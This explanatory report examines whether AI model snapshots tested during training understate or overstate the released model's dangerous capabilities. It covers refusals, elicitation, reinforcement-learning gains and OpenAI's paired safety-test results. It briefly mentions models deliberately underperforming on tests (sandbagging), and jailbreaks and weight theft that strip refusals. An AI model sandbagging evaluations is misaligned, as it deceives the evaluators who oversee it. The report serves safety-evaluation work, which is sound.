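# Whether Earlier Training Snapshots Understate or Overstate a Released Model's Dangerous Capabilities

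## What does it mean for a snapshot to understate or overstate the released model?

Dangerous-capability testing assesses whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, ideally before the developer releases it. It usually covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests in-house and often give outside evaluators access too. Developers use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

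Evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and a developer can save a copy at any point, called a snapshot (developers usually say "checkpoint"). A snapshot tested while training continues understates the released model if its result on a measure of dangerous capability is lower than the released model's, and overstates it if its result is higher. The same snapshot can understate the released model on one reasonable measure and overstate it on another.

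### From text prediction to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Most of its knowledge of virology or network protocols probably comes from this stage, but a pretrained model is awkward to test because it continues a text instead of carrying out a request. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of member developers' practice by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a benchmark run on an early-stage model may not be informative before further training.

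Post-training is everything after pretraining. It starts with instruction training, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and rewards for success push its weights towards whatever worked, which tends to raise scores. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or limit its help with them, which tends to lower scores. Finally, the developer picks a late snapshot as the release candidate, which becomes the released model if no problems turn up.

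xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining followed by a post-training phase that mixed practice on tasks and tools with demonstrations of correct refusals. The reinforcement learning used human feedback, automatically checkable answers and grading by models. Because skills and refusals can be trained in the same phase, a late snapshot may already refuse many requests and may still lack some of the released model's skills.

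Developers save snapshots throughout training, but dangerous-capability tests mostly make sense on those from post-training. Developers have reason to test before the model is final because testing takes time. For models near a threshold of concern, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that the more demanding tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive a candidate, and longer if early findings call for a closer look. A developer that wants results before launch either freezes the model for that period or gives testers a version that may still change.

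Testers also use a version outside this path, the helpful-only model, which the developer has trained without refusals, or has removed them from, purely for testing. Some developers give it extra training in the capability of concern. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "pre-mitigation" model. A developer can make a helpful-only version from an early snapshot or from the finished model, so readers can't tell from the label alone how far along in training the tested weights were.

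### Safeguards outside the weights

Users of a released model also encounter safeguards outside the weights. One is the system prompt, instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Another is the classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. For example, xAI serves Grok 4 Fast to outside programmers with a fixed system prompt about its safety policy and filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons.

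These outer layers can change a result substantially even when the weights stay the same. On a test of how often the model lies under pressure, Grok 4 Fast in its reasoning mode answered dishonestly 47% of the time, and adding a few lines about answering truthfully to the system prompt reduced that to 21%. This test measures honesty, not dangerous skill, but the system prompt can also affect refusals. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

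A fair comparison of a snapshot with a released model needs the same outer safeguards on both, or none on either. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, presents the two as configurations of one language model, with extra safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers in its place, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone who ran a biology test through Fable would therefore be scoring a mix of two models. Anthropic also recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early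 testing, so the mix changes from one release to the next.

### Measured score and underlying capability

The measured score is the share of test tasks that a version completes in a given setup, with refusals counted as failures. Underlying capability is the share it could complete with good prompting and tools and no refusals. Between the two lies elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A simple model connects them:

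m = c × e × (1 − r)

Here m is the measured score, c is the underlying capability, e is the share of that capability that elicitation draws out, and r is the share of tasks the model refuses.

In a hypothetical example, the released model is more capable than the snapshot, testers are better at eliciting its capabilities than they were with the snapshot, and the released model has learned to refuse some requests.

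| | Snapshot | Released model | Gap (released minus snapshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying capability, c | 0.50 | 0.60 | +10 points |
| Share elicited, e | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Refusal rate, r | 0 | 0.40 | |
| Measured score, m | 40% | 32% | −8 points |
| Score without refusals, c × e | 40% | 54% | +14 points |

The snapshot overstates the released model's score by 8 points and understates its capability by 10. Someone who saw only the two measured scores would conclude that the model became less dangerous late in training, and would be wrong about what it can do. The released model scores the same as the snapshot when 0.54 × (1 − r) = 0.40, which gives a fairly modest refusal rate, r, of about 0.26. Any higher rate makes the released model look weaker.

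Removing refusals from the comparison helps, but it does not isolate capability. Of the 14-point gap in the bottom row, 8 points would remain if elicitation had stayed at 0.80 (0.60 × 0.80 = 48%), and the other 6 come from better elicitation. In a real test, testers see only the product of c and e, and a low product can mean a weak model or a poor setup. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2. Expert teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability.

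The formula also assumes that the model refuses solvable and unsolvable tasks at the same rate. This is doubtful, since tasks that look alarming enough to refuse may be harder or easier than the rest. With 54% of tasks within reach and 40% refused, the score could fall anywhere from 14%, if the model would have solved every task it refused, to 54%, if it would have failed them all. A model may also give a vague or partial answer instead of refusing outright, or deliberately underperform ("sandbagging"), and a tester who doesn't notice will mistake this for low capability or weak elicitation. The formula also leaves out chance, which can make the same weights score several points apart on two runs of a short test.

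Even c can change after release, because it depends on what counts as good prompting and tools at the time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a new model comes out, so months later someone may get a model to do things that nobody could get it to do at launch, even with the weights unchanged.

### Which comparison matters depends on who has access

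The released model's score with its refusals and outer safeguards in place is the relevant measure of what an ordinary user gets. In the example, that score is 32%, or lower once classifiers block some requests. The snapshot's 40% overstates it, so a developer who relied on the snapshot would be too cautious about ordinary use.

A determined misuser can lower r with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. If a jailbreak halved the example's refusal rate to 0.20, the released model would score 43%, already above the snapshot. A persistent attacker may also raise e by building better tools, although the classifiers can still block requests that go through the developer's servers. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their elicitation to what the relevant adversary could realistically achieve, from people who rely on common jailbreaks to those with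 the resources to strip out safety restrictions. The 54% is a much better guide than the 32% to what a determined misuser could achieve, and the snapshot understates it.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and the system prompt, and can train the refusals away. The relevant figure is then c, which is 60% in the example, or higher if the thief teaches the model new skills. The theft may also happen before release, and the Forum lists weights compromised during training among the reasons to test some capabilities early. In that case the snapshot is the model that poses the danger, so its test results do not need to represent any other model.

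A helpful-only model is meant for these last two cases. When Anthropic tested models on running harmful influence campaigns, it found that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, while the fully trained model refused. The refusals are reassuring about ordinary users, but only the helpful-only result is relevant to someone who has got past the refusals.

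### Why there are so few pairs to compare

To measure the gap, evaluators need to run the same test on the snapshot and the released model, with the same tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. Many published reports cover only one version. The Grok 4 Fast card is typical, though xAI is unusually clear in it about which version it tested, stating that it ran all its evaluations on "a near-final release checkpoint". With safeguards removed, that snapshot solved 30% of the 40 hacking exercises in CyBench and scored 54.5% on the text questions of a virology troubleshooting test. xAI gives no matching scores for the released model and doesn't say how much training came between the two versions. The difference may well have been trivial, but readers can't determine its size or direction from the card.

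This matters for xAI's conclusion that Grok 4 Fast remains below the larger Grok 4 in dual-use capability (skill that serves both legitimate and harmful ends). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' safety testing and listed Grok 4 among the models whose final tests used the released version. If both descriptions are exact, xAI compared a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast with the finished version of Grok 4, whereas the Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models at similar stages of development.

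The Institute made the same entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but not for the models from Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Testing the released version is the better practice because it needs no stand-in. But it doesn't provide evidence about the gap between earlier snapshots and the released model unless the developer also publishes the snapshots' scores on the same tests.

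Descriptions of the newest models don't always make clear which weights the testers had. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR (a nonprofit evaluator) and Frontier Design tested "the underlying model before release". That wording suggests they tested it without Fable's added safeguards, but the model could have been either an early snapshot or a release candidate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared later the same month. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse. If a test counted refusals as failures, a score from before such an adjustment could be wrong for the released model even if the model's skills had not changed.

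Anthropic has sometimes tested more widely. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran dangerous-capability tests on the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained ones. It then had another model grade 1,000 of the transcripts for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to the system card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some developers want to test a nearby snapshot in full, then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within set bounds. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum judged these techniques "not yet reliable" and said that developers therefore made conservative estimates of how much capabilities might still change.

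## How much can training after the snapshot raise dangerous capability?

A developer that tests a snapshot has to judge how much the remaining training will add. Open models with published intermediate versions give some idea. During their last stage of reinforcement learning, scores on knowledge questions mostly fell or changed little, coding scores mostly rose by a few points, and scores on one mathematics competition rose by 2 to 33 points. The largest gain came where the snapshot had probably received the least similar training beforehand. Most of these tests measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly, so the results indicate how large the gap between a snapshot and the released model can get, but they don't provide an estimate for any particular model.

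### How reinforcement learning changes a model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked mathematics answers against the known result and ran test cases on programming answers. It rewarded correct answers, and also answers that put the reasoning and the result in the required places.

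The next step compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is one answer's reward and A is its advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

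DeepSeek restrained each update by capping the credit for shifting any one word's likelihood and by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model. But it replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a task in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is about 81%. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to under 2% at 0.1%. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model already solves sometimes, although practice on those may also help with harder ones.

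Training after the snapshot can still produce very large gains. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and over 10,400 steps its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Performance jumped at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Anyone who had tested a snapshot from step 8,000 and extrapolated the trend would not have predicted the jump.

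### Three reasons why a score rises

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. It may instead have become more reliable at problems it used to solve occasionally. Or it may be better at following instructions, formatting its answers and using tools, so it now gets credit for work it could already do. In the formula m = c × e × (1 − r), new problem-solving ability raises underlying capability, c, while greater reliability and better formatting raise the share elicited, e.

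Formatting alone can reduce a benchmark score to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model family, describes an example. When researchers trained a model on text containing special markers for chat turns, it began printing them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 49% to zero. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, it scored 46%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the grading software, which could no longer pick out the answers.

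Much of this kind of gain comes early, from instruction training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares four public versions of the older OLMo 2 7B on recalling information from earlier in the prompt. The pretrained model failed 194 of 400 times, and the instruction-trained version failed 58 times. Two further stages, the second using reinforcement learning, reduced failures only to 49 and then 48. On this test, a snapshot from before instruction training would have badly understated the finished model's ability, but one from just after it would have come close.

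### Gains in the last reinforcement-learning stage

*Tülu 3* (2024) describes a three-stage recipe for post-training, which Olmo 3 also follows. The first stage is instruction training. The second is preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. The Allen Institute published scores after each stage, and DeepSeek did much the same for R1. The table shows percentage scores before and after the last stage of reinforcement learning.

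| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2 → 86.4 | 81.9 → 80.9 | 91.0 → 90.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.6 → 56.7 | 47.9 → 48.6 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
| Short factual questions (PopQA; SimpleQA for DeepSeek) | 37.0 → 30.9 | 28.5 → 25.0 | 24.9 → 30.1 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.0 → 80.6 | 35.2 → 67.8 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
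| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 81.9 → 83.3 | 49.6 → 54.7 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| Tool calls (BFCL) | – | 58.6 → 58.8 | – |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | – | – | 45.6 → 49.2 |

The columns are not comparable with each other because the developers used different settings and sometimes different editions of a test. Small changes may also be noise. When the Allen Institute reran tests on the same model, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on MMLU and PopQA, 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on GPQA. Both Olmo models' changes on GPQA may therefore be noise, but the falls on PopQA are real.

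In mathematics, the gain depended heavily on earlier training. The Think model had already learned from examples to write long chains of reasoning, and it gained only 5 points on AIME. The Instruct model, which the Allen Institute designed for quick answers without such reasoning, gained 33. DeepSeek-R1's AIME score rose from 59% to 74% in its first round of reinforcement learning and by under 2 points in its second. DeepSeek attributes the small second gain to the amount of reasoning practice in the earlier stages. Judging how much a model could improve after a snapshot therefore requires knowing how much practice of the relevant kind was still to come, not just that the snapshot came late in training.

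Coding gains varied more than the table suggests. In its last training stage, DeepSeek-R1 gained barely a point on LiveCodeBench, but its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 45% to 53%. A tester using only LiveCodeBench would have concluded that the snapshot was nearly as good at coding as the final model.

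The evidence is thinnest for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Olmo's score for tool calls hardly changed, but its reinforcement-learning data had no category for tool use. DeepSeek's model gained under 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the company reports that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. A developer that has solved the problem of slow evaluation could well see larger gains, so the agentic figures in the table are a poor upper limit.

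### How close these tests come to dangerous capabilities

Coding ability is relevant to hacking, and scientific knowledge to biological weapons, but the stage-by-stage tables for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 include no tests of hacking or virology troubleshooting. The tests closest to biology are GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, and LitQA2, which asks about findings in biology papers. The last training stage raised the larger Olmo Instruct model's LitQA2 score from 53% to 56% but lowered the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model's score from 43% to 38%. These results are too inconsistent to show whether the last stage tends to raise or lower scores.

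Writing correct step-by-step instructions is arguably closer to what a would-be weapon builder wants from a model. *How2Everything* (2026) tests this with ordinary procedures collected from the web. A very small model, OLMo 2 1B, scored 6.39 before post-training and 5.96 after. The drop is slight, and one weak model provides little evidence about frontier models.

A better test would be easy to design by adapting *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) to use hacking exercises. The paper ran the same 76 tasks on 16 versions of Olmo 3 7B Think, most of them from within the reinforcement-learning stage, with the same system prompt and scoring. It measured whether the model pursues instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, rather than what it can do. For now, more direct comparisons come from closed models, including OpenAI's near-final and launched versions and the UK AI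 Security Institute's two snapshots of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### What earlier studies of GPT-4 found

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after training on human feedback. Its average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

Scores on individual exams changed more than the average did. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, with AP Chemistry up 13 points and AP Microeconomics down 13. Some of these changes are surely due to chance. On the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, a rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. OpenAI also used different snapshots for its headline exam results: one from March 2023 for multiple-choice questions, a non-final one from February for written answers, and one from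 December 2022 for the semifinal of the American biology olympiad.

METR (2024) got a very different result from the same base model when it measured agentic work. Its 195 tasks included repairing a faulty server and researching answers online. The pretrained GPT-4 completed 5% (±2) of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6), both using the same simple program for running the agent. METR then gave the released model better tools and prompts, and added a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

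The two results are compatible if most of the agentic gain came from getting better at following instructions and using tools. OpenAI's exam prompts included worked examples, so the pretrained model only had to continue the pattern and choose a letter. An agent has to issue valid commands, read the output and keep going. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and more effort would probably have narrowed the gap. It also chose tasks partly because its agents could do some of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between versions. Only two of the tasks were hacking puzzles, and together they counted for 2% of the total score.

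METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily add much capability once a developer has trained a model competently as an agent. Consistent with this, METR (2026) found that the specialised agent programs Claude Code and Codex did not give Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 longer time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) than METR's own did. Both METR studies are about tools and prompts around a model, but a developer that continues reinforcement learning after a snapshot changes the model itself. OpenAI's finding about exams is now less reliable as a general rule. Its human-feedback training rewarded answers that people preferred, whereas R1-Zero's rise on AIME came from thousands of steps of rewards for correct answers.

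### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting versions on single attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting versions overtook them on every benchmark and in every model family. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning scored about 9 points higher at 128 attempts than the version with it.

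Because more attempts allow more lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics questions that the models could solve. The pretrained model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the pretrained model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. As training went on, the single-attempt score rose while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. This was apparently because the model concentrated on approaches that had worked and stopped using others.

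If dangerous capabilities follow this pattern, an early snapshot would understate what the released model can do in a single attempt and overstate what it can do in 256. Both results would be correct, because a user who tries once and an attacker who automates hundreds of attempts have different chances of failing.

The experiments are limited evidence here because the models were small by current standards, the main coding model had only 832 steps of reinforcement learning, and the tasks called for a single answer rather than a series of actions. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might get past the ceiling they found.

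The Allen Institute extended the Olmo 3 Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, which raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 72.5% to 78.1% and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6% to 68.1%. Performance was still rising when the institute stopped for lack of computing power. But these are average scores for single attempts, so the gains could come from greater reliability or from new ability.

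In the same report, preference tuning is a clearer case of new ability. It raised pass@k on AIME at every number of attempts tested, up to 32, so it did more than make existing solutions likelier. The better answer in each training pair came from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter one being trained, so the new ability may have come from the stronger model. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can acquire new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's answers. If a developer plans this kind of training after the snapshot, repeated attempts on the snapshot are a less reliable guide to the released model's capabilities.

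*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities above those of its base model when the developer plans the order of the tasks. This is plausible because a model gets no training signal from a hard problem it never solves. After practice on easier problems, it may begin to solve the hard one occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then reward those successes.

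The reply most relevant to dangerous capabilities is Zhai (2026), *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, which varied both the number of attempts an agent got and the number of rounds in which it could act. On tasks that required combining several steps, the reinforcement-learning agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result for mathematics. Training on example solutions, with matched data, reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, so Zhai attributes the gain to the agent's own exploration rather than to the extra data.

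*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more sceptical assessment, describing the base model's limits as "largely unbreached". It attributes this to the reliance on the model's own attempts, the vast number of possible actions and the scarcity of rewards. But it also describes a newer method, RL-PLUS, as able to exceed those limits.

Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a new ability. In a hypothetical task with 20 steps that must all succeed, a snapshot that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If later training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but for practical purposes the model has gained a new ability, and no realistic number of attempts on the snapshot would have revealed it. Long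 hacking operations have this structure, so the results on mathematics offer little reassurance about them.

### What repeated attempts on a snapshot can anticipate

On shorter tasks, repeated attempts can reveal a good deal of what later training will bring. If a snapshot solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

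A snapshot that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, since 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72. If late reinforcement learning then produces a released model that succeeds 72% of the time on its first attempt, the snapshot's 12-attempt result will have predicted that rate. A snapshot with a 1% success rate would need 126 attempts to reach the same figure. If the success rate were zero, no number of attempts would produce a success, so repeated attempts can't predict an ability that the snapshot entirely lacks.

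An average score is not enough to estimate how much later training could raise a snapshot's score. Suppose two snapshots each score 10% on a set of tasks. The first succeeds on every task in a tenth of its attempts, so it would solve about 72% of them if given 12 attempts at each. The second always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it would stay at 10% with any number of attempts. Training that only made the model more reliable could therefore greatly raise the first snapshot's score but not the second's. To distinguish these cases, testers need success rates for individual tasks, or at least pass@k at several values of k.

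It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each is a fresh run in identical conditions, but not when one attempt affects the next, such as when a failed login locks an account. Even when attempts are independent, 12 attempts with one success are not always as useful to an attacker as one reliable attempt. Someone breaking into a computer can usually tell at once which attempt worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks and scarce materials to find out. Greater reliability can therefore make a model more dangerous even if it adds no new ability.

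### When late training lowers scores

Late training can also damage skills that it doesn't target. As the Olmo Think model improved at mathematics and following instructions, it lost 6 points on PopQA, many times the normal variation between runs, and more than 9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 20.7% to 14.1% on PopQA. Training on example answers can also lower scores. When the Allen Institute gave a development version further instruction training on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3% to 64.5%, and it did worse on every test reported.

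Accuracy on Chinese factual questions fell from 66.9% to 63.7% in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, even though accuracy on the similar English test rose. That stage also rewarded harmless answers, so refusals may account for some of the fall. R1-Zero was trained from the same pretrained model as R1 but is not an earlier snapshot of it. A tester who used it as a stand-in for the released R1 would have overstated R1's ability at science and greatly understated its ability at programming. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA's graduate science questions, against 71.5% for R1, but its Codeforces rating was almost 600 points lower.

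A model that scores lower after further training may still have the underlying ability. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a demanding recall test fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity, showed no clear decline. The model may have kept the information but become worse at using it, though the probe result doesn't prove this. If it did keep the information, an attacker might recover the lost performance with a little extra training.

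Training can also unintentionally change how often a model refuses. During the longer Olmo run, the model's score on a group of safety tests rose from 68.8% to 83.6%, although the reinforcement-learning data had no safety category. More frequent refusals could hide a gain in skill on a dangerous-capability test.

If the pattern in these open models carries over to other models, an early snapshot should understate hacking ability more than biological knowledge. Hacking draws on coding and tool use, which developers reward heavily in training and programs can check. Virology troubleshooting depends more on knowledge and on practical judgement that is hard to score automatically, so an early snapshot might be as good at it as the released model, or even slightly better. This expectation would be wrong if a developer found a good way to reward answers to laboratory problems.

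## Does safety training remove dangerous capability or only lower the score?

In the published comparisons, safety training mostly lowers the score and seems to leave the capability in place. The clearest example is in OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The version without safety training ordered DNA through a web browser in 92% of attempts, and the safety-trained version never did. But the two were equally good at finding a virus genome with the same browser tools, and the safety-trained version scored slightly higher on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Anyone comparing a snapshot from before safety training with the released model could easily mistake the fall in DNA orders for a loss of skill.

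### How safety training lowers a score

Outright refusal is the easiest cause of a low score to recognise, because the record shows a short apology and no attempt. How often a model refuses depends heavily on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The same model can therefore score very differently on two tests of the same knowledge.

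Partial answers are harder to spot. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which offer general information but leave out details that someone could use to do harm. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related request earns:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical case, complete instructions for a weapon might rate 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so score 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. In a test record, that explanation is a fluent, relevant answer without the quantities or steps the grader looks for, and it can look much the same as a weak model's answer.

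Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models gave safe answers about equally often, but the safe-completion model's safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, where a hard refusal scores 1. A program that counts only stock refusals would probably count fewer in the safe-completion model, even though it was about as safe. The experiment didn't test what either model could have written without safety training, so it isn't evidence about underlying capability.

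In agentic tasks, a model may work normally and then refuse a particular step. The full record shows successful tool calls followed by a refusal, but a summary table shows only a failure. Even a low refusal rate adds up over a long task. If a model refuses 5% of the time at each of 20 steps, it will finish only about 36% of attempts (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), even if it never makes a mistake. OpenAI (2024) reports in its o1 system card that o1-preview often refused to reimplement OpenAI's API, which lowered its score on some parts of the agentic tests.

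If safety training has actually reduced a model's skill, the model attempts the task and gets it wrong. It should also do worse on harmless tasks that need the same skill, such as troubleshooting a protocol for an ordinary bacterium instead of a dangerous one. Evaluators can check for this, but they need to look for refusals on the harmless tasks too. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful (one asks how to "kill" a Python process), o3-mini complied 99% of the time without safety training and 88% with it.

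### Scoring only the attempts that the model did not refuse

Leaving out refusals and calculating the success rate on the remaining attempts corrects the score only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty, which they often aren't.

Suppose a model can answer 40 of a test's 50 questions about general laboratory methods and 15 of its 50 questions about particular pathogens, or 55% of the whole test. If it refuses 40 of the pathogen questions at random, it should get about 3 of the other 10 right, for a measured score of 43%. Leaving out the refused questions raises the score to 43 out of 60, or 72%, which overstates the model's ability by 17 points. If the model had instead refused the questions it was best at, leaving them out would make the score too low.

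In long agentic tasks, leaving refusals out of the score tends to discard the most successful attempts, because a model often has to make progress before it reaches the step it refuses. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts fail early and 40 reach the final step, where the model refuses 30 times and finishes 10 times. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 10%, and leaving them out gives 14%. But without refusals, the model might have finished up to 40% of the time. Scoring progress up to the refusal would show that 40 attempts reached the final step. OpenAI's agentic tests included subtasks that could be scored this way.

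Evaluators can compare two versions by scoring only the questions that both answered, but these may be the least dangerous questions in the test. OpenAI faced a similar problem when 46 biology experts compared its models' answers with human experts' answers. It published overall results only for the versions without safety training, because the safety-trained versions consistently refused at certain stages of the weapon-making process. This was the right choice, since an average over the remaining stages would have covered a different set of questions.

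Repeated attempts help evaluators measure capability if a model refuses a question only some of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave most models five tries at each problem. It averaged the tries that produced a usable patch, and counted the problem as failed if none did. If evaluators treated refusals in the same way, a model that refused four times and succeeded once would get full marks for that problem. But a model that refused all five times would get zero, even if it could solve the problem. To measure what such a model can do, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse or a way of asking that doesn't trigger refusals.

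### What OpenAI's paired tests found

OpenAI's system cards for o1 (December 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025) include many tests of both the "pre-mitigation" version and the safety-trained, or "post-mitigation", version. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the paired results still help show how safety training affects a score.

| Model | Test | Pre-mitigation | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
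| o3-mini | Ordering DNA with browser tools | 92% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Finding an Ebola genome file with browser tools | 92% | 92% |
| o3-mini | Long-form questions on biological weapons | Strong at four of five stages | Reliably refused |
| o3-mini | Fixing lab protocols (open-ended ProtocolQA) | 18% | 23% |
| o3-mini | Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 68% | 63% or lower |
| o3-mini | Reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes | 0% | 0% |
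| o1 | Political persuasion, win rate against GPT-4o | 47.1% | Refused |
| o1 | Machine-learning competitions, medal within ten attempts | 27% | 24% |
| o1-preview | Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| o1-preview | Finding an Ebola genome file, without the browser tools | 0% | 100% |

OpenAI does not explain why the safety-trained o3-mini scored 0% on ordering DNA. Refusal is the most likely reason, because the same model successfully used the same browser tools to find the Ebola file. But the safety-trained o1-mini ordered DNA in every attempt, so safety training doesn't always block this task, and o3-mini may have failed during the purchase for some other reason. OpenAI describes the results as success rates over 10 attempts, but 10 all-or-nothing attempts can't produce a score of 92% (11 out of 12 would). Even so, the fall from 92% to 0% is too large to be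 chance.

Without browser tools, both versions of o3-mini scored 0% on ordering DNA, so a tester who lacked those tools would have found no difference between the versions. Equal scores near zero provide no evidence that safety training left a skill intact. The same problem affects the test on OpenAI engineers' code changes, where OpenAI suspects that both versions scored zero because they followed instructions poorly and mixed up the format for using tools.

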